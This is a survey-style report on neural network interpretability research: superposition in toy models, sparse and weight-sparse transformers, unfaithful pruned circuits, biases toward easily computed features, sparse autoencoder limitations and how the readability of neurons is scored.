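When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, what it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

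In a regular pentagon, a feature with value 1 produces a reading of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the 0.31s as false signals. A negative bias b can remove those too. With b = −0.45 and the directions lengthened to compensate, the network reproduces a value of 1 exactly but turns a value of 0.5 into 0.28. Training produced a mild version of this compromise.

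Some pairs of features still cause serious errors when they are present together. Suppose the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon and b is zero. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, the network outputs only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. The network can tolerate these errors because at 90% sparsity about 92% of inputs contain at most one of the five features.

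Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair ½, and a corner of a pentagon ⅖. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like these. They thought the geometry looked too elegant to be true and suspected that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

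### Codes over several neurons

The vector h in this model, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so one can ask whether a feature gets its own neuron only after adding an activation function, h = ReLU(Wx). Elhage and colleagues did this with ten features and five neurons, again making some features more important than others.

| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
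|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20–50% | 3 | 3, across 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5, across 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6, across 4 neurons |
| 5–8% | none | 8, across 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | none | 10, across 5 neurons |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. In the middle rows, single-neuron attribution is right for some features and wrong for others in the same layer. The table shows the best of 1,000 networks at each setting, so results from a typical training run are less tidy.

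Elhage and colleagues point out a flaw in this task. Copying features doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, so training will, where possible, shift the neurons into the range where ReLU returns its input unchanged. They therefore trained other networks to compute absolute values, which do require ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network that handled each feature separately would need two neurons per feature. The trained networks had 40 neurons for 100 sparse features, and they computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them.

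Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. The strongest activations of these neurons come almost entirely from the main feature, while weaker ones come from a mixture of features. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would wrongly call such a neuron monosemantic. Researchers have found the same pattern in language models. Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that the toy models resemble larger ones, but they also wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

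Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied how networks compute with overlapping sets of neurons. They trained a network with 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a formula made of eight clauses. Each clause joined two inputs with AND, as in "x₃ and x₁₁", and the formula was true if at least one clause was true. As in the exclusive-or network, one neuron can compute an AND, for example as ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1). Eight neurons would therefore have been enough to compute the formula.

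The trained network used several neurons per clause instead. Inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights into neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and each of these neurons computed an approximate AND of the two. Neuron 4 also served three other clauses, including "x₀ and x₄". It therefore responded to inputs 3 and 4 together about as strongly as to 3 and 11, although 3 and 4 don't belong to the same clause. The network distinguished the two pairs because 3 and 11 shared six neurons, while 3 and 4 shared only two. Neuron 3, which had a negative output weight, cancelled much of the remaining false signal.

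An attribution to neuron 4 alone would miss most of this. The right description is a direction with a handful of nonzero weights, which falls between a single neuron and a sum over the whole layer. The neurons are also polysemantic, and a shortage of neurons can't explain this because the network had twice as many neurons as clauses. Adler and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that training is more likely to arrive at a solution with overlapping codes because there are many more of them than solutions with separate neurons.

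Because the correct formula was known, they could check whether the computation can be read from the weights alone. For each input, they took the absolute values of its weights into the hidden neurons and looked for the other input with the most similar pattern. With enough training data, this method almost always recovered the entire formula without using activations or a second network. In harder tests with clauses of four inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, training errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. The results cover only formulas in true-or-false logic, mostly in networks with a single hidden layer.

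*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a stronger causal test of such codes in a trained toy network with 100 features. Each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The test placed one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the network's top output was the feature whose neurons received the values. The top output therefore depended on which neurons were active, not on their exact activation values.

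### A language model with a known set of active neurons

Invented features make for clean experiments, but they are much simpler than language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, and restricted its neurons so that a researcher can list exactly what each MLP layer does. The model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 entries. Its MLP layers compute

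MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer and K = 8. The output of a layer is therefore always a weighted sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron. This is a different sort of answer key from the one in the toy models. The researcher knows which neurons were active and what each one added, but training determined what they mean, so that still needs testing.

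Korznikov and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
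| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |

The second row shows that a wider layer alone accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found an understandable pattern for each, such as loud noises or the lesson a character learns at the end of a story.

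Small groups of these neurons were often enough to reproduce a prediction. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons alone produced 95% of that probability, and removing them from the full model reduced it to about a fifth. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed to reach 95% was 12, and 15 of the prompts needed at most 50. Neurons that are enough to reproduce a prediction may still not be necessary for it. In a sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons were enough to predict the last word, but removing them left about 90% of its probability intact. The model evidently had other routes to the same answer, which a researcher would miss by stopping at the first circuit.

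The model is most useful as a test of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the third layer, giving each 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. They compared each vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream with its closest learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 means perfect recovery. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.24.

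The sparse autoencoder did poorly even though the true vectors were a valid solution to its training problem. It also reconstructed the layer's output well, with a normalised error of 0.038, compared with 0.01 for the transcoder. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the vectors a network uses. Even the transcoder's average cosine corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

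The comparison may favor transcoders somewhat, since a transcoder has nearly the same form as this MLP layer. Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of active features and the rule for selecting them, and the transcoder did better each time. They think this is because a transcoder has to imitate what the layer does to its input, while a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the output from directions that play no part in the computation. The gap could be a different size for an ordinary MLP layer, which isn't limited to eight active neurons.

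The same model shows, in a controlled setting, how polysemantic neurons can arise. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average response to each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's response. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one for body parts and one for time expressions. Each dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined, with a typical cosine of 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled comparison.

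This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts if an ordinary layer approximates a much wider, sparser one. But in this experiment the wider layer already existed, and the dense layer was trained only to copy it. The result shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a language model, but not whether neurons in ordinary models arose that way. The sparse model's neurons also respond mostly to surface patterns and simple story conventions, and a model this small cannot learn features for abstract reasoning.

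### Setting most weights to zero

The Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons are active but lets every neuron connect to the entire residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the proportion they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about one activation in four.

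Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, and the network has few. Limiting the connections also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero. Single entries of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, are therefore reasonable candidates for features.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when every other activation was fixed at its average. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with similar overall prediction error. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance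 on that task.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either type. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention module uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

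Each neuron represents one simple feature on this task, and single-neuron attribution works. The components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Only some parts of the circuit kept the same meaning across the whole training text.

A more complicated circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, allowed Gao and colleagues to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and produces two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets in ten words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in twenty give 0.1, the same as one in ten. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and the full model did make this error. Extra opening brackets in a comment caused the opposite error. Long lists also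 caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models use a related method.

The circuit diagrams make the models look better understood than they are. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that seemed simple and spent about a day explaining each by hand. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They could only partly explain the third task, keeping track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. On harder tasks, features were still spread over several polysemantic units, though less than in dense models. OpenAI's own summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

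Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Even in a sparse model, the pruning procedure can find a neat circuit that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, where a phrase such as "when Rita went home," should be followed by "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible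 version of the task, which used "she" and "he".

Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things. Drori also found a unit that detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

Another test compared the circuits' predictions with the full model's on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right about 81% of the time. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, because they used the opposite-gender shortcut, which the full model didn't rely on.

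Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training itself is at fault. Drori's experiments also replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. One commenter on the post explained that unfaithful circuits can arise because a search with many units to choose from can remove a set whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter suggested checking whether the circuit still works when random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the units outside it are removed.

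In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted the rule as good if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, the rule applied to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered no more than 25%.

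By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had such a rule, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. So sparse training makes individual parts easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable description. A rule also describes only where a weight matters, not what it computes there. The rules mostly test for a particular word or its immediate neighbours, so the method could miss weights with more abstract roles.

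### Connecting sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention module and MLP layer. They then edited the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. When a string opened with a double quotation mark, the edit made the dense model much more likely to close it with a single one. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

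These edits show that a direction in the dense model affects its choice of quotation mark, and that a single channel in a sparse model can help to find that direction. But the dense model may not compute the choice in the same two steps, even if the bridge translates the relevant information correctly. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

Larger sparse models would be a better comparison, but they are difficult to build. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described scaling as a challenge in November 2026. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim left larger models, ideally ones that perform tasks with several steps, to future work. Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic about limiting activations instead of weights. From their 35 small models, they estimate that cutting the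 number of active neurons from 64 to 8 would require only about 2.3 times as many neurons to reach the same prediction error. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for much larger models.

Gao and colleagues propose building sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuits to look for in dense models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They don't expect to train a leading model to be sparse or to explain one completely. They accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case better training methods would not produce a readable circuit.

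## Experiments on how networks store easy and hard features

In the toy models of superposition, a feature took up more of the network if errors on it were penalized more heavily. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, penalized errors on all features equally and varied how hard the features were to compute. In most of their networks, features that did the same job were not equally visible in the activations.

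### Two features with the same job

Their basic experiment used a network that consisted only of ordinary neuron layers. It had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons. The input was a list of 32 binary numbers (the paper's appendix gives 64), and the network had to output two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature copies an input, A. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs W, X, Y and Z are 1. The other inputs are noise that the network must learn to ignore. The main runs used four copies of A so that each feature involved four inputs. With a single copy, the results were only slightly weaker.

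The two features are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. The output layer reads each feature from the last hidden layer with a weighted sum. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explains. They used linear regression to predict the activation vector h from the feature's value f, and computed

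R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − Wf‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²)

where W is the fitted list of weights and h has its average subtracted. This is the reverse of a linear probe, which predicts the feature from the activations. A probe can read a feature perfectly even if the feature explains very little of the activations' variance.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in this experiment and the hard one around 5%. For a feature that equals 1 in half of the cases, R², the share of variance explained, is proportional to the squared length of the difference-of-means vector. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that the easy feature moves the activations about 3.2 times as far as the hard one. The output layer can compensate by using weights about 3.2 times as large for the hard feature, so the gap need not affect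 the network's answers.

The network uses both signals. The researchers could flip its answer about the easy feature on every test input, without changing any answer about the hard one, by shifting the activations along the easy feature's difference-of-means vector. The same procedure worked for the hard feature, with smaller shifts.

The gap also appears in individual neurons. In one trained network, the researchers repeated the measurement for each of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. The neurons that ended up with the most information about the hard feature had started with the most about the easy one. A few neurons became more selective for the hard feature's inputs. Across ten networks, hard features also relied on fewer neurons than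 easy ones. A researcher who labelled each neuron with the feature that best explains it would label most of them "easy" and could miss the hard feature.

### Why the hard feature explains so little

One possible reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. Even before training, a linear probe could decode this feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature.

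Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other, to separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. The gap in variance explained narrowed when networks learned the hard feature first, but the easy feature still explained more.

The other reason they give is that a network can compute a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas copying a single input has no such alternatives. For example, a network can compute an exclusive-or by checking "at least one, but not both", or by checking "only the first" and "only the second" separately. These two methods produce different intermediate signals, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other.

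The two-neuron exclusive-or network also shows how intermediate signals reduce the share of a layer's variance that a feature explains. If all four input cases are equally common, the neurons have variances of 0.5 and 0.1875, or 0.6875 in total. The exclusive-or explains none of the first neuron's variance and 0.0625 of the second's 0.1875. That is only one eleventh of the layer's variance, although the layer's only purpose is to compute the exclusive-or. The rest comes from the number of inputs that are 1, which the network must compute as an intermediate step.

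To allow for such intermediate signals, the researchers gave every possible combination of the hard feature's inputs its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together, which counts any signal that depends only on those inputs. In networks that had learned both features at once, the gap was still large. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and the hard feature's inputs sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. Learning order and the variety of possible codes therefore account for most of the difference. However, the measure favors the hard feature because it also counts leftover copies of W, X, Y and Z that play no part in the answer. Even in an untrained network, these labels explained more variance than the easy feature did.

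Features that were 1 in only 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features that were 1 in half of them. Deeper networks had larger gaps in explained variance, while width made little difference. With a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, some common training algorithms eventually produced networks in which the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one, but plain gradient descent did not.

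### Transformers and vision models

The next experiments used small transformers with an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. In one task the model had to check strings of letters for exact matches, for matches in all but one letter, and for an odd number of matches. Just before the output, the simpler features explained more variance. Features that the model had to report earlier also explained more, whatever their difficulty. At the end of the encoder, no feature explained much variance, but those that depended on more letters tended to explain more.

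For strings of nested brackets, the encoder's and decoder's last layers differed more sharply. The maximum depth of nesting dominated the encoder's last layer, while the type of the first bracket, which requires no knowledge of the structure, dominated the decoder's. In a third task, with English sentences, the number of possible answers also affected how much of the variance a feature explained. The identity of the noun in a given role explained much more of the variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural, probably because each possible answer has its own output unit.

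Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. In plain convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors across the image, colour explained the most variance. In ResNets, which also add each block's input to its output, shape explained the most, even though colour was still the easiest feature to learn. When the images contained three objects instead of one and the model gave yes-or-no answers, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both designs. Further tests suggested that the extra objects were the main reason for the change.

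In both designs, relations, such as whether two objects had the same colour, also accounted for less variance than the basic properties of one object. But the gaps in this experiment had nearly disappeared by the last hidden layer. Networks therefore often, but not always, store easy features more strongly. Researchers cannot correct for this with a fixed adjustment, especially in a language model whose features nobody knows in advance.

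### Why methods that fit variance favour the easy feature

Principal component analysis is the simplest case. Suppose the total variance is 100, the easy feature's direction has 50 of it, and the hard feature's direction, at right angles, has 5. A direction at angle θ from the easy one, tilted towards the hard one, has variance

50 cos²θ + 5 sin²θ

This is largest at θ = 0, so the first component is the easy feature. The hard feature comes after every direction with more than 5. Up to eight more such directions could share the remaining 45, so the hard feature could be as late as the tenth component.

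Lampinen and colleagues confirmed the effect in their networks. Using only the first two components, a network got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. When they trained networks on more easy features, each additional one moved the hard feature down by one component. A plot of the first two components showed two distinct clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

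A sparse autoencoder has more freedom in its choice of directions, but its training also rewards it for reproducing large signals:

1. Suppose that a feature, when present, adds s units along a direction at right angles to all the others.
2. If the autoencoder leaves the feature out, the squared error is s².
3. If it represents the feature with activity z, the error plus the sparsity penalty is (s − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = s − λ/2.
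4. Representing the feature therefore saves (s − λ/2)². If s is λ/2 or less, it saves nothing, and the autoencoder does better without it.

With the gap from the main experiment, the easy feature could have s = 3.2 and the hard one s = 1. If λ = 1, representing the easy feature reduces the loss by about 7.3 and representing the hard one reduces it by 0.25, a ratio of 29. If λ = 2, the autoencoder drops the hard feature. For an autoencoder limited to a fixed number of active features, omitting the smallest signals likewise increases the loss least.

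The preference shown by this calculation need not lead the autoencoder to omit the hard feature. With a weak penalty and enough learned features, representing it would still lower the loss. Lampinen and colleagues showed the effect for principal components and inferred that sparse autoencoders could "potentially" neglect important features for the same reason, but they did not train any sparse autoencoders.

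A researcher who already suspects that the hard feature is present can easily find its direction with a linear probe, but an unlabelled search that ranks directions by variance will find the easy features first.

Ablation and similar interventions only partly solve the problem. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for strong signals, so they may confirm that an easy feature matters and never test the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effect that another feature would normally have on the output.

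### Tests in language models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the extreme case of one direction that holds most of the variance. Many language models have massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest that often depend little on the text. In the middle layers of ten models, these put 70–99.9% of the residual stream's variance along the first principal component. If w₁ is that component's share, then

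unexplained overall = w₁ × unexplained along it + (1 − w₁) × unexplained elsewhere

In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 1/890 of the variance lay elsewhere. The autoencoders failed to explain 33% of that part, but this was only 0.33/890, or about 0.04%, of the total variance. By the usual score, they would have explained 99.96% of the variance.

The dominant direction also distorted the search for important features. Delisle and Tan ranked learned features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second autoencoder that started from a different random seed. Among 50 features chosen at random from the affected models, typically 19 to 27 had no close match. Each autoencoder had represented the dominant direction with a different set of features.

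Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed the ranking. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models then had a match. The error in the rest of the activations fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested, so a single dominant direction explains only part of the autoencoders' error. Massive activations are also quite different from an easy feature such as A. The study confirms that high-variance directions can hide errors elsewhere, but it doesn't show that those errors come from failing to reconstruct complex features.

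Low-variance directions matter for a language model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) reduced the activations in the middle of GPT-2 to their largest principal components and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Components kept, out of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
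| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all | 100% | 47 |

Keeping the last 0.1% of the variance lowers perplexity from 145 to 47. Salfati also added a little noise along each component and found that, on average, the model was about equally sensitive to all of them. As with massive activations, nobody checked whether the low-variance directions held harder features.

One remedy is whitening, which rescales the principal components to have equal variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty, the average accuracy of classifiers that used a single learned feature rose from 75.7% to 81.2%. A score for how selectively the learned features affect one class of text rose from 0.021 to 0.098, while the share of variance explained fell from 81% to 77%. For autoencoders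 that keep a fixed number of active features, only classifier accuracy clearly improved.

Better scores with worse reconstruction are consistent with variance being a poor guide to useful features. However, Sarawatula and Klindt undid the rescaling before computing the reconstruction error, so large components still counted for more in that part of the training. Whitening the error as well would make the autoencoder reproduce a direction as faithfully as one with a thousand times its variance. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the objection that high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth finding.

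*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the idea to the language a text is written in. Its hypothesis is that language identity dominates a model's activations when it is easy to recognise and useful for prediction, and that the model then struggles to recall in one language a fact it learned in another. None of these studies takes a known hard feature in a language model and checks whether a sparse autoencoder finds it, which would directly test Lampinen and colleagues' inference.

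### Whether "bias" is the right word

One could object that a method that reports a strong signal is accurate, because the signal's strength is a real property of the network. Lampinen and colleagues take this objection seriously in their 2025 paper. A smaller disturbance is enough to flip a weaker signal, and the earlier experiments showed that strong signals also influence later learning. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the activations, with both features equally predictive of its label, it relied more on the easy feature, at least when both were highly predictive.

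They answer that the bias lies in the conclusions people draw. In one example, they compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which measures whether two systems represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Networks trained on the same hard features sometimes appeared less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easy features. A researcher who took similar activations as evidence of similar computations would group the wrong networks together.

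Researchers who ignored variance and gave equal weight to all 64 dimensions of the two-feature network's last hidden layer would mostly study activity that is irrelevant to its behaviour. The output layer computes only two weighted sums, so at most two of those dimensions can affect the answers. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from everything the system can do and looking for whatever produces each behaviour. This is practical for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model. They also warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the signals that are easiest to detect. The effect would be worse if those signals were also the easiest to interpret.

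Homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted data, shows how hard it can be to infer a computation from activations. A simple version hides each number by adding a secret random key and keeping only the last two digits. With the keys 58 and 71, the numbers 3 and 4 become 61 and 75. Someone who doesn't know the keys can add these to get 136, and keep 36. The owner of the keys subtracts 58 + 71 = 129 from 36 to get −93, then adds 100 to return to the two-digit range, which gives the correct sum, 7. Full schemes also allow multiplication, so they can carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

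At every step, the system holds an encrypted number that only the owner of the keys can interpret. A regression from the true values to the encrypted ones would explain almost no variance, and a linear probe would fail too. The example, which Lampinen and colleagues present as the worst case, shows that a system can compute with information that no simple method can read. It gives little reason to think that language models work this way, because such schemes are too slow for many practical uses and training probably favours more direct encodings.

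### Complexity in an image classifier

The networks in these experiments had only a few features, and the researchers chose them all. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, looked at features that a network had developed by itself. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and used a dictionary method to extract 10,000 directions from its last hidden layer. For each one, they measured how early in the network a linear probe could read it:

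K = 1 − (1/n) × (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

Here Iₗ is the information about the feature that a linear probe can extract from layer l. A feature that the probe can read from the first layer onwards has a low complexity K, and one that becomes readable only at the end has a high K. The score assumes that each layer makes the feature as linearly readable as possible. If earlier layers store the feature in a form that a linear probe can't read, K will overstate its complexity.

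Features with low complexity scores included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Parts of people and signs of low image quality scored in the middle, while ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs had some of the highest scores. Simple features passed from early layers to the last one almost unchanged, while the network built up complex ones gradually. Features with higher scores also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

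By the end of training, complex features generally contributed less to the classifier's decisions than simple ones, though this was not yet true after the first pass through the training images. The most important features became simpler during training, in that probes could read them from earlier layers. So in an ordinary classifier, unlike in the controlled experiments, simple features often do matter more, and it may be reasonable to study the strongest signals. However, the complex features still contributed, and the dictionary that supplied all 10,000 features was fitted to reconstruct the activations. If methods fitted this way neglect weak signals, some of the most complex features may be missing from the sample.

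### Easy to compute and easy to understand

An experiment that favours easily computed features doesn't necessarily favour features people can understand. A weighted sum of forty inputs with arbitrary weights takes a single step to compute, but a person would find no meaning in it. Whiskers and insect legs are among the hardest features for this network to compute, yet a small child can recognise them.

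The two properties are related, though, and the clearest evidence comes from logical rules. In a classic experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, which *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* repeats online, people learn to sort eight geometric objects into two groups. This is usually fairly easy when the rule depends on one attribute, such as colour. The most complicated rule is a three-way exclusive-or, which is similar to Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature but smaller, and memorising the eight answers may be the best way to learn it.

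In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) tested whether networks have more difficulty learning categories that take longer logical formulas to describe. Feldman had earlier found that the length of a category's shortest formula predicts how hard it is for people to learn. Four yes-or-no properties allow 16 different objects and 65,536 ways to divide them into members and non-members of a category. The researchers trained 25 small networks on every category and found that those with longer shortest formulas were generally harder to learn.

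The length of a formula depends on the available operators. An exclusive-or needs a long formula if the only operators are "and", "or" and "not", but a short one if "exclusive-or" is also an operator. Formula length matched difficulty for the networks less well in languages that included this operator. Whiskers may be a similar case, since people have a word for them and a visual system that finds them easily, while the classifier had to build a detector out of simpler parts.

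Several studies of language models connect the two properties more loosely. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes learned features in a structured notation and finds that features in later layers need longer and more abstract descriptions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features as Pythia models train and finds that general grammatical detectors, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, replace earlier detectors for particular words.

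Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, measured how a feature's complexity relates to when it develops. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features of a small Pythia model from 1 to 5, based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly. More complex features tended to reach full strength later in training, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explains about 10% of the variation in timing.

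## Studies of how readable neurons and combinations are

Claude rated the complexity of Pythia features using the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Researchers use the same kind of evidence to judge whether a unit (a neuron or a direction) has one clear meaning that a person can put into words. These readability scores are relevant to two of the survey's claims. The extra generality of directions has a practical use if directions are much more readable than neurons, and some features are probably easier for people to understand if readability varies widely between units.

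### How researchers score readability

The most common procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of inputs and keep the ones that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Show these top examples to a person or a language model, who writes a short description of what they share.
3. Give the description to a judge, who predicts the unit's activation on inputs that played no part in step 2.
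4. Compare the predictions with the true activations, for example by computing their correlation.

In the three-neuron layer from the start of the report, someone who saw only the Dallas and Houston texts would probably describe neuron 1 as "Texas". Given four new texts with the same activations as the originals, a judge using this description would predict high values for the two Texas texts and low values for the contract and the recipe. The true activations are 3, 2, 3 and 0, so their correlation with the predictions is only 0.41. For the sum of neurons 1 and 2, the correlation is 1.

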